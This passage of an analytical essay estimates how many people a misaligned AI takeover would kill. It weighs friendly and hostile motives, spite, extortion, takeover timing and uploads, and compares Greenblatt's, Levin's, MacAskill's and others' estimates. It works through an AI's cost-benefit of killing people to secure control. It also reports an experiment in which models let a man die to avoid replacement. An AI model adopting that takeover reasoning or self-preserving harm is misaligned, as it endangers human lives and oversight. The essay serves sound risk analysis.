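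MacAskill and colleagues show how valuable it can be to learn more before acting. In their example, a foundation can spend $10 million either on preventing malaria, which will provide 100,000 years of healthy life, or on getting hens out of cages. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the hens' conditions matter enough to make the second grant worth 3.8 million years of healthy human life, and that otherwise the grant is worth nothing. On these figures, it should choose malaria prevention. But if it could first learn whether the hens' conditions matter that much, it would have a 1% chance of gaining an extra 3.7 million years, so the information is worth 37,000 years, more than a third of what the malaria grant would provide.

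An AI with no rivals could stop to think for an hour and lose only about one part in 44 trillion of the reachable universe. But learning more is useful to the AI only if it might change what the AI does, and the AI could easily decide against us. A credence of 1 in 10,000 that it should spare humans can protect them completely while the AI remains in doubt, but if it settles the question, it should expect to find in our favour only once in 10,000 times. One commenter answered the letter in the voice of an AI that wanted to fill the universe with squiggles. It would keep humans while it worked out the best strategy, but it warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long".

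The doubt may not have to last long, however. Most of what the AI loses by sparing humans comes from delaying its first probes. Once they have left, killing us would gain it little more than the Sun and its planets, out of at least 10²¹ stars. If killing humanity might be as bad as losing a thousandth of everything, a credence of one in a billion billion would then be enough to protect us. Moral questions may also be harder to settle than factual ones. Soares's AI could scan human brains to become almost certain that humans hadn't seen through its lies, but there is no comparable test for whether killing them is wrong.

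An AI that only wanted to keep its options open could scan everyone's brain, store the scans and let the people die. Miller and colleagues make a similar request as a last resort, asking an AI that is determined to kill us to make sure first that it can bring us back. This would take perhaps a trillionth of its resources and would preserve nearly everything it might later want from us.

Moral doubt protects living people more than option value does, because an AI that thinks killing might be wrong can't remove that worry by keeping copies of people unless it is also confident that a person restored from a scan is the same person who died. In the invented example, suppose the AI has a 1% credence that the restored person is someone else, in which case scanning everyone would be as bad as killing them. Its expected loss from scanning people and letting them die would be 10⁻⁹ of everything it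 values, about sixty times what it would lose by waiting a month so that they could live.

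## Weak motives that count against sparing humans

An AI with a slight reason to keep humans alive may also have a slight reason to want them gone. Christiano argued in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* that small motives would decide whether humans survive, but he also said that an AI's slight preferences about humans could go in either direction. His list of likely causes of extinction includes an AI that just doesn't like humans very much.

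This is a challenge to the fourth premise of the argument for survival, that no stronger motive points the other way. Let h be the largest share of its resources that the AI would give up to have humans dead. It spares them only if

w > c + h

An AI might have a hostile motive that it would give up a millionth of its resources to satisfy. That motive would hardly matter if sparing humans took a hundredth of the AI's resources, but it would matter a thousand times as much as the resources needed if sparing them took only a billionth.

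We can add hostility to the made-up example in which w is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between 10⁻¹⁵ and 1. Suppose the AI certainly has some motive to spare humans, has a hostile motive with probability r, and that a hostile motive could have any strength in the same range. If a is the chance that w exceeds c, then

chance that humans live ≈ a − r × a² ÷ 2

| Cost of sparing humans (c) | No hostile motive | 1 in 5 chance of one | Certainly has one |
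|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 40% | 38% | 32% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| 10⁻¹² | 80% | 74% | 48% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 100% | 90% | 50% |

The pattern doesn't depend on the exact percentages, which are only illustrative. If hostile motives are as common and as strong as friendly ones, lowering the cost of sparing humans can never raise the chance of survival above a half, but uncommon hostile motives make little difference. The chance of survival therefore depends a good deal on what might make an AI want people dead, and on whether killing them is the only way to satisfy that motive.

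### Fear of a rival

Humans who have built one superintelligence might build another. Soares thinks it would be easier for an AI to take people apart than to make all its infrastructure safe against whatever they built next. He also expects killing them to be much easier than monitoring them, since monitoring would have to catch every attempt to build a rival while people did their best to evade it.

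One commenter replied that guarding humans would take few resources. The AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and they could also run the local machinery and look after the people. The commenter thought this would take little more energy than the humans' own bodies use, and less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. If each guard ran on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, five guards per person would need about 800 gigawatts in total, or two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Even a thousand times as much power would be a negligible share. Killing everyone may still be easier, as Soares says, but an AI with a slight motive to spare humans will accept some extra trouble.

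The guards would have to be extremely reliable, though. If there is a chance p that humans will one day ruin everything the AI has, keeping them alive means an expected loss of a fraction p of its resources. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources would need p to be below one in a billion. Christiano thought the AI could easily get p below that level, but nobody can calculate the figure. The danger would be greatest early on, because people confined to one solar system could hardly ruin everything once the AI had settled thousands of other galaxies.

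The AI could also take away what people would need to build a rival. Another commenter under Soares's post pointed out that it could seize all the advanced computer chips without killing anyone, and thought there were very few situations in which an AI would kill people only because it feared a competitor. A critic answered that people who had built one superintelligence would very probably build another if they kept trying. The first commenter didn't think a second one would seriously threaten an AI that already held all the computing power. Somebody else suggested destroying humanity's technology, since eight billion people without it wouldn't build a superintelligence any time soon, but added that most people depend on global supply chains and might die anyway, so an AI that wanted them to live would have to feed them.

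The security motive should weaken as the AI grows. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humans and AI, and assumes that the harm humans can do to an AI, as a fraction of what it could produce, shrinks as the AI becomes more capable. For example, losing one power station would cripple an AI that had two, but not an AI that had a billion. Mohseni worries that humans will lose their leverage and get a worse deal. But an AI also gains less by killing people who can't do it much harm, and Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett as arguing in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them.

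### A use for the Earth or for human bodies

To an AI that wants as much matter and energy as possible, the Earth is one planet among many. But Christiano mentioned an AI that wanted to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and that AI couldn't use Mars instead.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* listed other things an AI might want to do with the Earth, such as growing its economy, saving its ecosystem, making it beautiful or filling it with intelligent life. An AI that pursued any of these far enough could kill everyone. The commenter accepted that such wishes would probably be small unless developers trained for them fairly directly. But the argument for survival also depends on the AI acting on small wishes, so the commenter asked, "why not those bad ones, rather than the one we want?"

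Greenblatt replied that an AI could keep humans alive using few resources even while destroying the Earth, for example by moving them into shelters. An AI that wants a more beautiful planet has a reason to remove people from it, but not to kill them once they have left. A weak wish like this could therefore force people from their homes without threatening their lives, as long as the AI also had a slight motive to build the shelters.

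Moving people off Earth wouldn't satisfy every wish on the commenter's list, because some were about people, not the planet. An AI might want to cure cancer or make everyone obey the law, and a patient who moved to Mars would still have cancer. Killing every patient would eliminate the disease, but so would curing them, which a superintelligence could probably do with a trivial share of its resources. Even a very weak preference for living patients would then be enough to make it choose the cure.

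Human bodies are unlikely to be valuable as material, because they contain so little of the solar system's matter. Under Soares's post, one commenter suggested that an AI might instead value the information in our bodies, and hoped this would protect us. Another answered that an AI trying to learn as much as possible from a person would restrict what that person could do, and might take them apart to scan them. It would leave people free only if it wanted to know how they behave without restrictions and couldn't learn this by simulating them.

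Yudkowsky and Soares tell people who hope that an AI will find humans useful that something else would nearly always do the job better, a reply they repeat in the *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same point makes it unlikely that an AI would need to use people up for some special purpose.

### Wanting different people

Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so an AI could easily acquire preferences about them. Some of these will look friendly but be for something other than humans as they are, such as an edited version of humanity. Soares wrote that an AI that enjoys having humans around will spare them only if it enjoys this more than having "whatever plethora of puppets" it could build from their parts. An AI that wanted agreeable company might find humans less agreeable than companions it could make.

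An AI that wanted better companions than humans wouldn't need our atoms to make them. There are at least 10²¹ stars to build them from, so it would give up almost nothing by leaving us alone. It would have to change or replace us only if it wanted the people now living to be different, or wanted there to be no disagreeable people anywhere.

Greenblatt doubts that many AIs would end up with a wish like that. He thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably endorse something less specific than a concern with the condition of living humans. Suppose training leaves an AI with an urge to make its users calmer. On reflection, it might decide that it really values calm minds. It could make far more than eight billion of these, so altering us would add almost nothing to the total, and the AI would be indifferent to us rather than determined to change us.

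This reasoning also counts against some friendly motives. If reflection turns a wish to alter living people into a general fondness for calm minds, it could just as well turn affection for living people into a general fondness for charming people, and we would lose our protection. A friendly motive still protects us after this kind of reflection only if its general version applies to us. Respect for what existing beings want would still apply to us, but unfortunately so would a general wish to thwart them.

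### Dislike and threats

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an AI spiteful if, in at least some situations, it wants others not to get what they want, for its own sake. Spite is close to the opposite of preference-respecting care, and would be at least as dangerous to people who survived as to people who died. A spiteful AI might keep humans alive because living people have more desires it can frustrate.

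Spite could emerge from training without anyone intending it. If developers select AIs for outperforming others in shared tasks, an AI can improve its score by making the others do worse, and may come to value their failure. Macé and colleagues recommend avoiding this kind of selection and filtering out human feedback that could favour spite. These pressures are fairly specific, since a model rewarded for writing working code or helpful answers gains nothing from others' misery.

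An AI might also harm humans without disliking them, to put pressure on someone who cares about them. Greenblatt considers this possible, whether the AI makes the threat itself or carries one out for another system that compensates it, and thinks it would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. Others' willingness to compensate an AI for sparing us also creates this risk, because a distant civilisation that would give up ten planets to save us has shown that it would also lose something if we suffered.

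Giving in to a threat attracts more threats, whereas *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a successful bargain encourages more mutually beneficial trade. A civilisation could therefore decide to reward rescues but refuse all ransom demands, and AIs that could predict this would have little reason to threaten us. Some might do so anyway. Carrying out a threat makes a threatener's later threats more credible, although the essay says it would probably harm the threatener's reputation in most cases.

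### Would friendly motives be more common?

*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives the example of an AI that picks up slight preferences from human writing. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI would have to favour ideas people speak of fondly, because otherwise it "would care about Hell about as much as it cared about Heaven". They count this bias as one more thing that would have to go right.

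Current training discourages malice to some extent. People write about Hell mostly as a place to avoid, and developers reward models for being helpful and train them not to do harm. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested preferred saving lives to receiving money. This evidence doesn't show what an AI with hidden goals would want, but such an AI has no obvious reason to want people dead as an end in itself. It is more likely to be indifferent, which is still dangerous.

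Friendly motives also have the advantage of usually being compatible with an AI's other goals. An AI that slightly wants humans to live and also wants to redesign the Earth can usually do both. A hostile motive wins only if it is stronger than all the friendly motives combined and can be satisfied only by killing or drastically changing people. Spite, some threats and a wish for different people meet the second condition. Most of the commenter's plans for the Earth do not, and neither does fear of a rival once guarding against one takes few resources.

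That is a reason to expect the hostile motives in the table to matter less than the friendly ones, but not to ignore them. Greenblatt attributes only a small share of the deaths he expects to active motives to kill. His commenter's objection is more damaging to someone who relies on the AI wanting one particular thing, such as to preserve Earth with its present inhabitants. A vague attachment to humanity could take many forms, and many of them are incompatible with leaving people where they are.

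### Killing during the takeover

All of this applies to an AI that has already won. A weak motive will not restrain an AI that is still fighting for control, because killing people could affect whether it wins, and even a slightly better chance of winning is worth far more to it than a billionth of its resources.

In a test, existing models chose to kill to protect themselves. Lawfare describes an Anthropic experiment in which models could avoid being replaced by cancelling an alert and leaving a man called Kyle to die. On average they cancelled it about 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 94% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement. These are old models in an invented situation, and saving Kyle meant giving up far more than a billionth of what they stood to lose. They might well have spared him if he had posed no threat.

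Greenblatt and his commenters disagree about whether mass killing would help an AI take over. He was moderately persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which typically kill a much smaller share of a country's people than people might fear. Avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for those behind a coup, and he thinks this also applies to AI.

Several commenters thought an AI takeover would differ from a human coup, because the leaders of a coup want a population to rule and an AI has no such need. Greenblatt answered that leaders also need very few citizens in countries where most of the wealth comes from minerals. Another commenter replied that those leaders still need customers, and that a massacre could bring sanctions that stopped them from selling the minerals. An AI that planned to take over the whole world wouldn't have to worry about trading partners, and killing nearly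 everyone would remove its only intelligent opponents.

The comparison is also weak because seizures of power that meet strong resistance often turn into civil wars, so counting only those that stayed coups leaves out many of the deadliest. An AI would resemble the leader of a bloodless coup if it already ran much of the economy and the armed forces, and most people kept following its instructions.

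Greenblatt's better argument is about timing and uses AI 2027, a fictional scenario in which AIs gradually gain control before killing people. By the end, the AIs are so secure that killing people makes almost no difference to their prospects. Killing people at any earlier point would have added risk and provoked a stronger response, when the AIs could have kept gaining power instead. An AI might also want to keep human allies for a while.

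But waiting makes sense for an AI only if delay doesn't hurt its chances. If another AI might seize power first, or humans might discover its plans, a quick and bloody attempt becomes more attractive. Mohseni draws on a related idea from the study of war, that a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to respect today's terms later, so the side losing power may prefer to fight sooner. This could tempt humans to act early, and an AI that expected them to could be tempted to act even earlier. Spite would add to the danger. According to *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a spiteful AI minds the destruction of resources less when its opponent loses them too, and gets more satisfaction from winning.

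One commenter thought the outcome depended mainly on how powerful the leading AI was. An AI could comfortably spare people only if it had pulled far ahead, because one only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about countermoves. The commenter noted that Greenblatt and others consider such a sudden lead unlikely. Greenblatt agrees that weaker AIs would probably kill more people. He also thinks that having many AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death. Failed takeover attempts could kill large numbers of people before any AI succeeds.

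Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI at war may need to seize resources from people or build faster than its enemy. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. On his view, war between AIs would endanger humans less, but their fate would depend sooner on what the winner wanted.

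Even if killing people helps an AI take over, it may not gain much by killing everyone. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would improve its chances more than killing 30%. The benefit could come mostly from disabling governments and armies, and the last survivors in scattered villages might pose almost no threat. An AI with a weak motive to spare humans could then kill billions to secure its victory and still choose to spare the rest.

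## From weak motives to probabilities of survival

An estimate of survival has to cover both the takeover and what comes after it. Greenblatt made such an estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025). He guessed that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of people now living will die in expectation, and literal extinction is about 25% likely.

"In expectation" means the 50% is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Expected fatalities would be 50% if a takeover were certain to kill half of us, and also if it had an equal chance of killing everyone or no one.

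### Greenblatt's sum

Greenblatt begins with industrial expansion, because this is the cause of death that a weak motive could prevent. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70%. A strong motive, which he thinks perhaps 30% likely, would probably overcome obstacles such as impatience, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%:

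0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72

This is slightly cautious. If strong motives never failed, the result would be 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.74. Either way, the allowance adds only a few points, because most of the AIs with strong motives would have spared us anyway.

Greenblatt raises his estimate from 72% to 75% because the AIs might also not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain the 15%, but it happens to equal the chance that the AIs have no motive at all. It would follow if AIs with no motive killed everyone and AIs with an inadequate one left some survivors.

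He then turns these chances into expected deaths. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, cases where a high fraction of people die contribute 7, and cases where fewer die contribute about 7. The total is about 29%, which he rounds to 30%. These figures imply that about 70% of people die in the middle group of cases and about 9% in the mildest group.

AIs that actively want people dead, or want to change them beyond recognition, add an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction. (The section on weak motives that count against sparing humans explains why this seems unlikely.) The takeover itself also kills about 25% of people in expectation and has a 5% chance of killing everyone, assuming expansion wouldn't have killed everyone anyway.

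| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Expected fatalities |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| Hostile motives | 4% | about 7% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% |
| Greenblatt's total | about 25% | about 50% |

The 7% is not Greenblatt's own figure. It assumes that a hostile AI that stops short of extinction kills 70% of people.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. Simple addition counts some cases twice, though, since an AI that hates humans might also have boiled the oceans. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them wipes us out is

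1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.22

so Greenblatt's 25% is a point or three too high. For expected fatalities, he says that about 35% of people die in the 75% of cases without extinction. That adds 26 points, which he rounds down to 25, for a total of 50%. He doesn't show where the 35% comes from, but we can check the total another way. A person has to survive all three causes, and the chance of that is roughly

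0.71 × 0.75 × 0.93 = 0.50

where 0.71 comes from the unrounded 29% for expansion. The arithmetic holds up, and the rounding is trivial next to the uncertainty in the inputs.

If the AIs were certain to protect everyone from their industry, the first factor would become 1, and 30% of people would still die, mostly in the takeover. If the AIs had no motive to spare us, everyone would die. So on Greenblatt's other figures, weak motives can reduce expected fatalities from 100% to 30%, but no further.

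Greenblatt is especially unsure how many people the takeover would kill, and says it could be a majority or almost no one. One commenter thought his 25% estimate was too low, because an AI could start a nuclear war and then rebuild with robots, which would survive the war better than humans would. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a billion people directly and probably less than a quarter of humanity in total. The commenter conceded that their information was probably out of date. A war of that size would be consistent with the 25% estimate, which also has to cover engineered pandemics and failed takeover attempts by other AIs.

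### When kindness and payment share a cause

In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated a 35% chance that the AIs would care enough for their own reasons, and a 75% chance that trade would be enough if the AIs care about such trades and nobody offers more for some other outcome. The sections on slight kindness and on payment by others cover the arguments for these numbers.

If the two motives are independent, and both conditions always hold, the chance that the AIs have at least one of them is

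1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.84

which is almost exactly the original 85%. But Greenblatt didn't say how likely the conditions are. If they hold half the time, trade gives the AIs enough reason in only 37.5% of cases, and the chance of at least one motive falls to 59%.

The motives may not be independent. A commenter suspected that both of Greenblatt's estimates depended on how natural niceness is, and asked whether both would drop if he changed his mind about that. Greenblatt agreed there was "an underlying correlation". If he came to think that humans, on reflection, wouldn't care at all about rescuing other humans, he would treat that as evidence about both the AIs and the trade.

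To see how much this matters, suppose there is an even chance that niceness comes naturally to many kinds of mind. If it does, AIs are kind enough 65% of the time and trade is enough 95% of the time. If it doesn't, the figures are 5% and 55%. These invented numbers average to Greenblatt's 35% and 75%. The last column of the table is based on a stronger assumption, that an AI with the less common motive always has the more common one too.

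| How often the conditions for trade hold | Independent motives | Shared cause | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Half the time | 59% | 56% | 38% |
| A quarter of the time | 47% | 46% | 35% |
| Never | 35% | 35% | 35% |

A shared cause lowers the average by at most six points, much less than doubt about the conditions does. It has a larger effect on anyone who changes their mind about whether niceness is natural. The 78% in the top row is an average of 98% if niceness is natural and 57% if it isn't, so a person who becomes convinced that niceness is peculiar to humans can't rely on the original 75% for trade.

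Greenblatt also said that he had become a bit less optimistic. He now thought it maybe 35% likely that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something similarly bad, and maybe 25% likely that it would be effectively like extinction. If the motives are independent, his new figures give 35% only if the conditions for trade hold about four times in five. He gave no new totals for all causes combined, but if the 25% refers to expansion alone, including the other causes would raise the overall chance of extinction to about 32% and expected fatalities to about 57%.

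### A sceptic's inputs

The sceptical reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on Redwood's blog put the chance of even a little caring at no more than 10–15%, and gave 1% to the AIs' own preferences, 1% to trade with humans in other branches and 5–10% to aliens. The figure for the AIs' own preferences is so low because making an AI care about humans for their own sake would require alignment work to go very well, and if it went that well, the reader would not expect a takeover.

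We can redo Greenblatt's calculation with this reader's highest figure, 15%. We assume, as his numbers imply, that expansion kills everyone if the AIs have no motive to spare us, 70% of people if they have a motive that isn't enough, and 9% if the motive is enough. For simplicity, this version leaves out AIs that don't want to expand, so it starts at 52% instead of 50%.

| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Extinction | Expected fatalities |
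|---|---|---|
| No change | 22% | 52% |
| Hostile motives are twice as likely | 26% | 55% |
| A motive is twice as likely to fail (30%) | 22% | 57% |
| The takeover is twice as deadly | 27% | 68% |
| AIs are half as likely to have a motive (42.5%) | 61% | 76% |
| AIs have a motive 15% of the time | 86% | 91% |

The chance that AIs have a motive to spare humanity matters most. At the reader's 15%, expected fatalities would still be 86% even if motives never failed, no AI was hostile and the takeover killed nobody. Raising the chance from 85% to certainty would only reduce expected fatalities from 52% to 43%, because the takeover and hostile AIs would still kill people.

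The third row depends on AIs with inadequate motives leaving some people alive. If they instead killed everyone, the probability of extinction would start at 34% and rise to 46% when failures doubled.

A regular critic in the comments on Greenblatt's notes gave figures between his and the reader's. The critic thought nobody should put the chance of survival through the AIs' own niceness above about 25%, and would go much lower themselves. For trade, they thought it wrong to go above 50% "or really even 10%", and said that only doubts about their own reasoning kept them from going below 1%. With 25% for niceness and 10% for trade, the chance of at least one motive is about a third, the chance of extinction is 70%, and expected fatalities are 82%.

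### Whether an unasked upload is a death

Greenblatt counts an upload as a death only if the person would object to it on reflection. He didn't think the definition changed his numbers much, since keeping people physically alive takes few extra resources. His critic expected scanning to be the normal outcome, in which case the number of deaths depends mainly on the definition.

This example assumes that the death toll before anyone is uploaded is 52%, the figure from the simplified sum, and that some of the AIs then upload all the survivors without asking them.

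| Share of AIs that upload all the survivors | No upload is a death | Half of people would accept it on reflection | Every unasked upload is a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| 50% | 52% | 64% | 76% |
| 90% | 52% | 73% | 95% |

The definition changes expected fatalities by at most four percentage points in the top row, where Greenblatt would put himself, and by 43 in the bottom row. Two people who both expected 90% of AIs to scan the survivors could therefore agree about what would happen and still report expected fatalities of 52% and 95%.

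Under Greenblatt's definition, extinction requires every human to be dead. One person who was content to be an upload would prevent it, so the chance of extinction would stay at 22% in every row. If uploading someone without asking always counts as killing them, the chance would be 30% in the top row and 92% in the bottom row.

Consent can also be doubtful when the AI does ask. Greenblatt's critic described an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between dying, living modestly in a shelter, and being uploaded to live a thousand times better. Most people might choose the upload, but the critic called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". They guessed that most people currently consider uploading closer to death than to survival, but that most fully informed people wouldn't consider it death, and suggested an online poll to check. Greenblatt was tempted to say that uploading isn't death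 if people would be fine with it on reflection, but he found the question messy and not that important.

### What other people have estimated

In 2023, two years before Greenblatt's notes, Christiano wrote in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but he put the chance at "more like a 50% than a 99%". He also complained that Soares had done a bad job of explaining why the chance wasn't more like 1%.

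Greenblatt was gloomier then than he later became. In the same discussion, he gave a 50% chance that misaligned AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover. If they did, he thought there was a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction after a takeover. When someone asked why his figure was so high, he said he felt that day that the 50% should be closer to a third. He later edited the comment to give a 40% chance that more than half of humanity dies and a 20% chance that more than 99% does.

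He used a different definition for his later estimate of 25% for extinction, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean he had become more pessimistic. In 2023 he didn't count an AI as killing people if it let everyone live out a normal lifespan but didn't let human civilisation continue afterwards. By his 2025 definition, an AI that stopped people from having children could cause extinction without shortening anyone's life.

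In 2024, Matolcsi argued that his plan to compensate AIs for sparing humans made a strong case against putting more than 80% probability on an AI killing every human. He gave no estimate of his own, but quoted Christiano's 50% probability of billions of deaths as a good summary of the resulting outlook.

John Clark Levin's estimate, from 2026, is much higher than Greenblatt's at 89% expected fatalities given a takeover. Levin gets there from three chances that don't assume a takeover. He gives 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant of humanity in a zoo, 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. The 89% comes out if a takeover means the first two cases, and about half of humanity dies in the second:

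(29 + 4) ÷ (29 + 8) = 0.89

On this reading, a takeover that kills hardly anyone isn't included. Levin presumably thinks people stay in control in most of the 63%. But if a tenth of those cases were such takeovers, expected fatalities given a takeover would be 76%, and if half were, they would be 48%, slightly below Greenblatt's figure. So part of the gap between the two estimates may come from how often each person expects an AI to take control without killing many people.

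Levin also disagrees with Greenblatt about partial survival. He compares a takeover to a plane crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill a middling share of the passengers, because few combinations of speed and angle would kill only half of them. Similarly, he thinks few superintelligences would be just dangerous enough to kill half of humanity. People faced with boiling oceans would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or have a reason to kill them all. Deaths would also rise steeply once hospitals, power grids and armies collapsed.

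The argument is weaker for an AI that has already won. Greenblatt's AIs could put people in shelters before the oceans boil, and a defeated population in shelters poses little threat. But others share Levin's doubts about middling death tolls. Linch, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote in May 2026 that "anything like 35% death rate" was implausible, and thought rates below 5% and above 95% were each more likely, even in a very violent takeover. This is consistent with an average of 35%, which would result if 95% of people died in a third of cases and 5% in the rest.

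Linch was replying to the philosopher William MacAskill in the comments on a post by Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* MacAskill estimated that, if AI disempowers humanity, the human species has a more than 50% chance of continuing past 2100, and maybe 80% or more. He reasoned that current civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so only a tiny fraction of AIs would have to care a tiny amount about human survival. They might keep humans alive out of nostalgia, or to honour promises they had made to win people over.

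MacAskill's figure is the probability that the species survives, which is a weaker requirement than Greenblatt's. The species would continue if a few AIs sheltered ten thousand people while the others killed everyone else. MacAskill's estimate also covers a broader range of scenarios, because he expects people to feel fairly happy about most of the ways AI might disempower them, while Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes cases where humans hand over power in deals that the AIs largely keep.

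*Quick polls on AGI doom*, which ran on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, asked for probabilities given AGI (AI with roughly human-level general abilities), not given a takeover. The median answer was 15% for mass loss of life, from 12 responses, and also 15% for disempowerment without mass loss of life, from at most seven. Someone who gave both median answers and assumed that AIs took control in every case of mass loss of life would expect it in half of all takeovers. That matches Christiano's 50%, but the sample is tiny, and one respondent gave 15% for mass loss of life and 60% for disempowerment without it, which would imply mass loss of life in one takeover in five.

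| Estimate | Assumes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Misaligned takeover | 50% chance that over 99% die, 33% that everyone does |
| Greenblatt's later edit | Misaligned takeover | 40% chance that over half die, 20% that over 99% do |
| Matolcsi, 2024 | Misaligned takeover | At most 80% chance that everyone dies |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Misaligned takeover | 50% expected fatalities, 25% chance of extinction |
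| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, December 2025 | AGI | 15% chance of mass death (median) |
| Levin, 2026 | AI takeover | 89% expected fatalities |
| MacAskill, May 2026 | Human disempowerment | Over 50%, maybe 80% or more, that the species continues past 2100 |

Several of these figures are close to 50%, but they don't confirm one another. Greenblatt and Christiano developed their views in the same discussions, Matolcsi was quoting Christiano, and MacAskill called Greenblatt's notes probably the best thing written on expected fatalities. There are also no past AI takeovers to check the estimates against. One reader of Greenblatt's notes said they never knew how seriously to take such percentages, and came away doubting that anyone knows enough to give one.

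The 25% chance of extinction and the 50% expected fatalities both assume a takeover, but they are also easy to quote without that condition. A reader had to go back through the notes to confirm the assumption, and asked Greenblatt to state it in his conclusion, which he did. The version on Redwood's blog gives the totals in its last paragraph without the condition. Someone who thinks a takeover is 20% likely would divide both figures by five, which gives a 5% chance of extinction from this cause and expected fatalities of 10%.

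### Whether the numbers should change anything

Greenblatt says that people probably shouldn't act differently if they conclude that a takeover would kill 25% of people in expectation instead of 90%, or that extinction would be 10% likely instead of 90%. On any of these figures, a takeover is a catastrophe that humanity should work hard to prevent. In 2023 he wrote that it would be "totally insane" to depend on an AI's slight kindness or to think that such kindness made the situation acceptable.

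We can test this with the polls. The median respondent thought it unacceptable to develop AGI if the chance of doom was 1% or more, though only five to seven people answered. About 80% of those who answered a separate question didn't count disempowerment as doom. Suppose that doom means extinction. If a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, the chance of doom reaches 1% when a takeover is 4% likely. If it has a 90% chance, a takeover only needs to be 1.1% likely. By the median respondent's standard, anyone who thinks a takeover is more than 4% likely should oppose building AGI in both cases, and Greenblatt is right that the difference doesn't matter to them.

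Whether a takeover would kill most people matters much more to someone who would accept a higher risk of doom. One respondent would accept an 80% chance if doom mostly meant mild disempowerment, because AIs that took control would probably still help people to end poverty and ageing. That reason no longer holds if a takeover would kill most people. Another participant objected to the question itself, comparing it to asking what percentage of the world's population one is willing to kill in expectation. They considered a million and a billion both monstrous answers. With a 10% chance of takeover, Greenblatt's 25% and 90% come to 200 million and 720 million expected deaths.

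The numbers can also affect which dangers people work on. Hutchinson asks why people who care most about the very long-run future now pay less attention to human extinction and more to small groups of humans using AI to seize power. One reason she gives for working on misaligned AI is that it might have no use for humans, whereas human tyrants usually want other people around. That reason is weaker if MacAskill is right that humanity would probably survive disempowerment. He argues that AI safety is about who guides the future, since AIs that took over would settle the stars whether or not humans survived.

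People disagree more sharply about what to say in public. Greenblatt wrote his notes partly to explain why he expected more deaths than someone else, and partly to reject the view that everyone would almost certainly die after a takeover. The commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* thought such claims were misleading unless true, and pointed out that Yudkowsky was saying on podcasts that we would almost certainly all be killed. The commenter compared this claim, if it was false, to climate activists claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill every human.

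Soares agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology. But he thought that outcome unlikely, so he wasn't hiding it. He also saw no need to mention more exotic possibilities, such as aliens restoring us from scans. He pointed out that most people believe in some kind of afterlife but still warn their friends about deadly dangers without mentioning it.

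That is a fair defence of leaving out the aliens, but the stronger objection is about confidence. In the simplified sum, extinction is 95% likely only if the AIs have about a 5% chance of having any motive to spare us, whether kindness or payment, and 99% likely only if that chance is about 1%. Anyone who tells the public that everyone will almost certainly die after a takeover needs to be nearly sure that the AIs won't care about us and nobody will pay them to spare us, or that they will kill everyone for some other reason. Soares said in 2023 that he had given limited attention to these questions.

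Matolcsi asked people either to stop claiming that the chance of everyone dying is above 80% or to explain why his argument is wrong. He thought they could truthfully tell parents that there is a fairly big chance that AI will kill their children. He also recommended talking more about AIs taking control, because a takeover is easier to argue for than the death of everyone, and because people don't like the idea of AIs ruling them.
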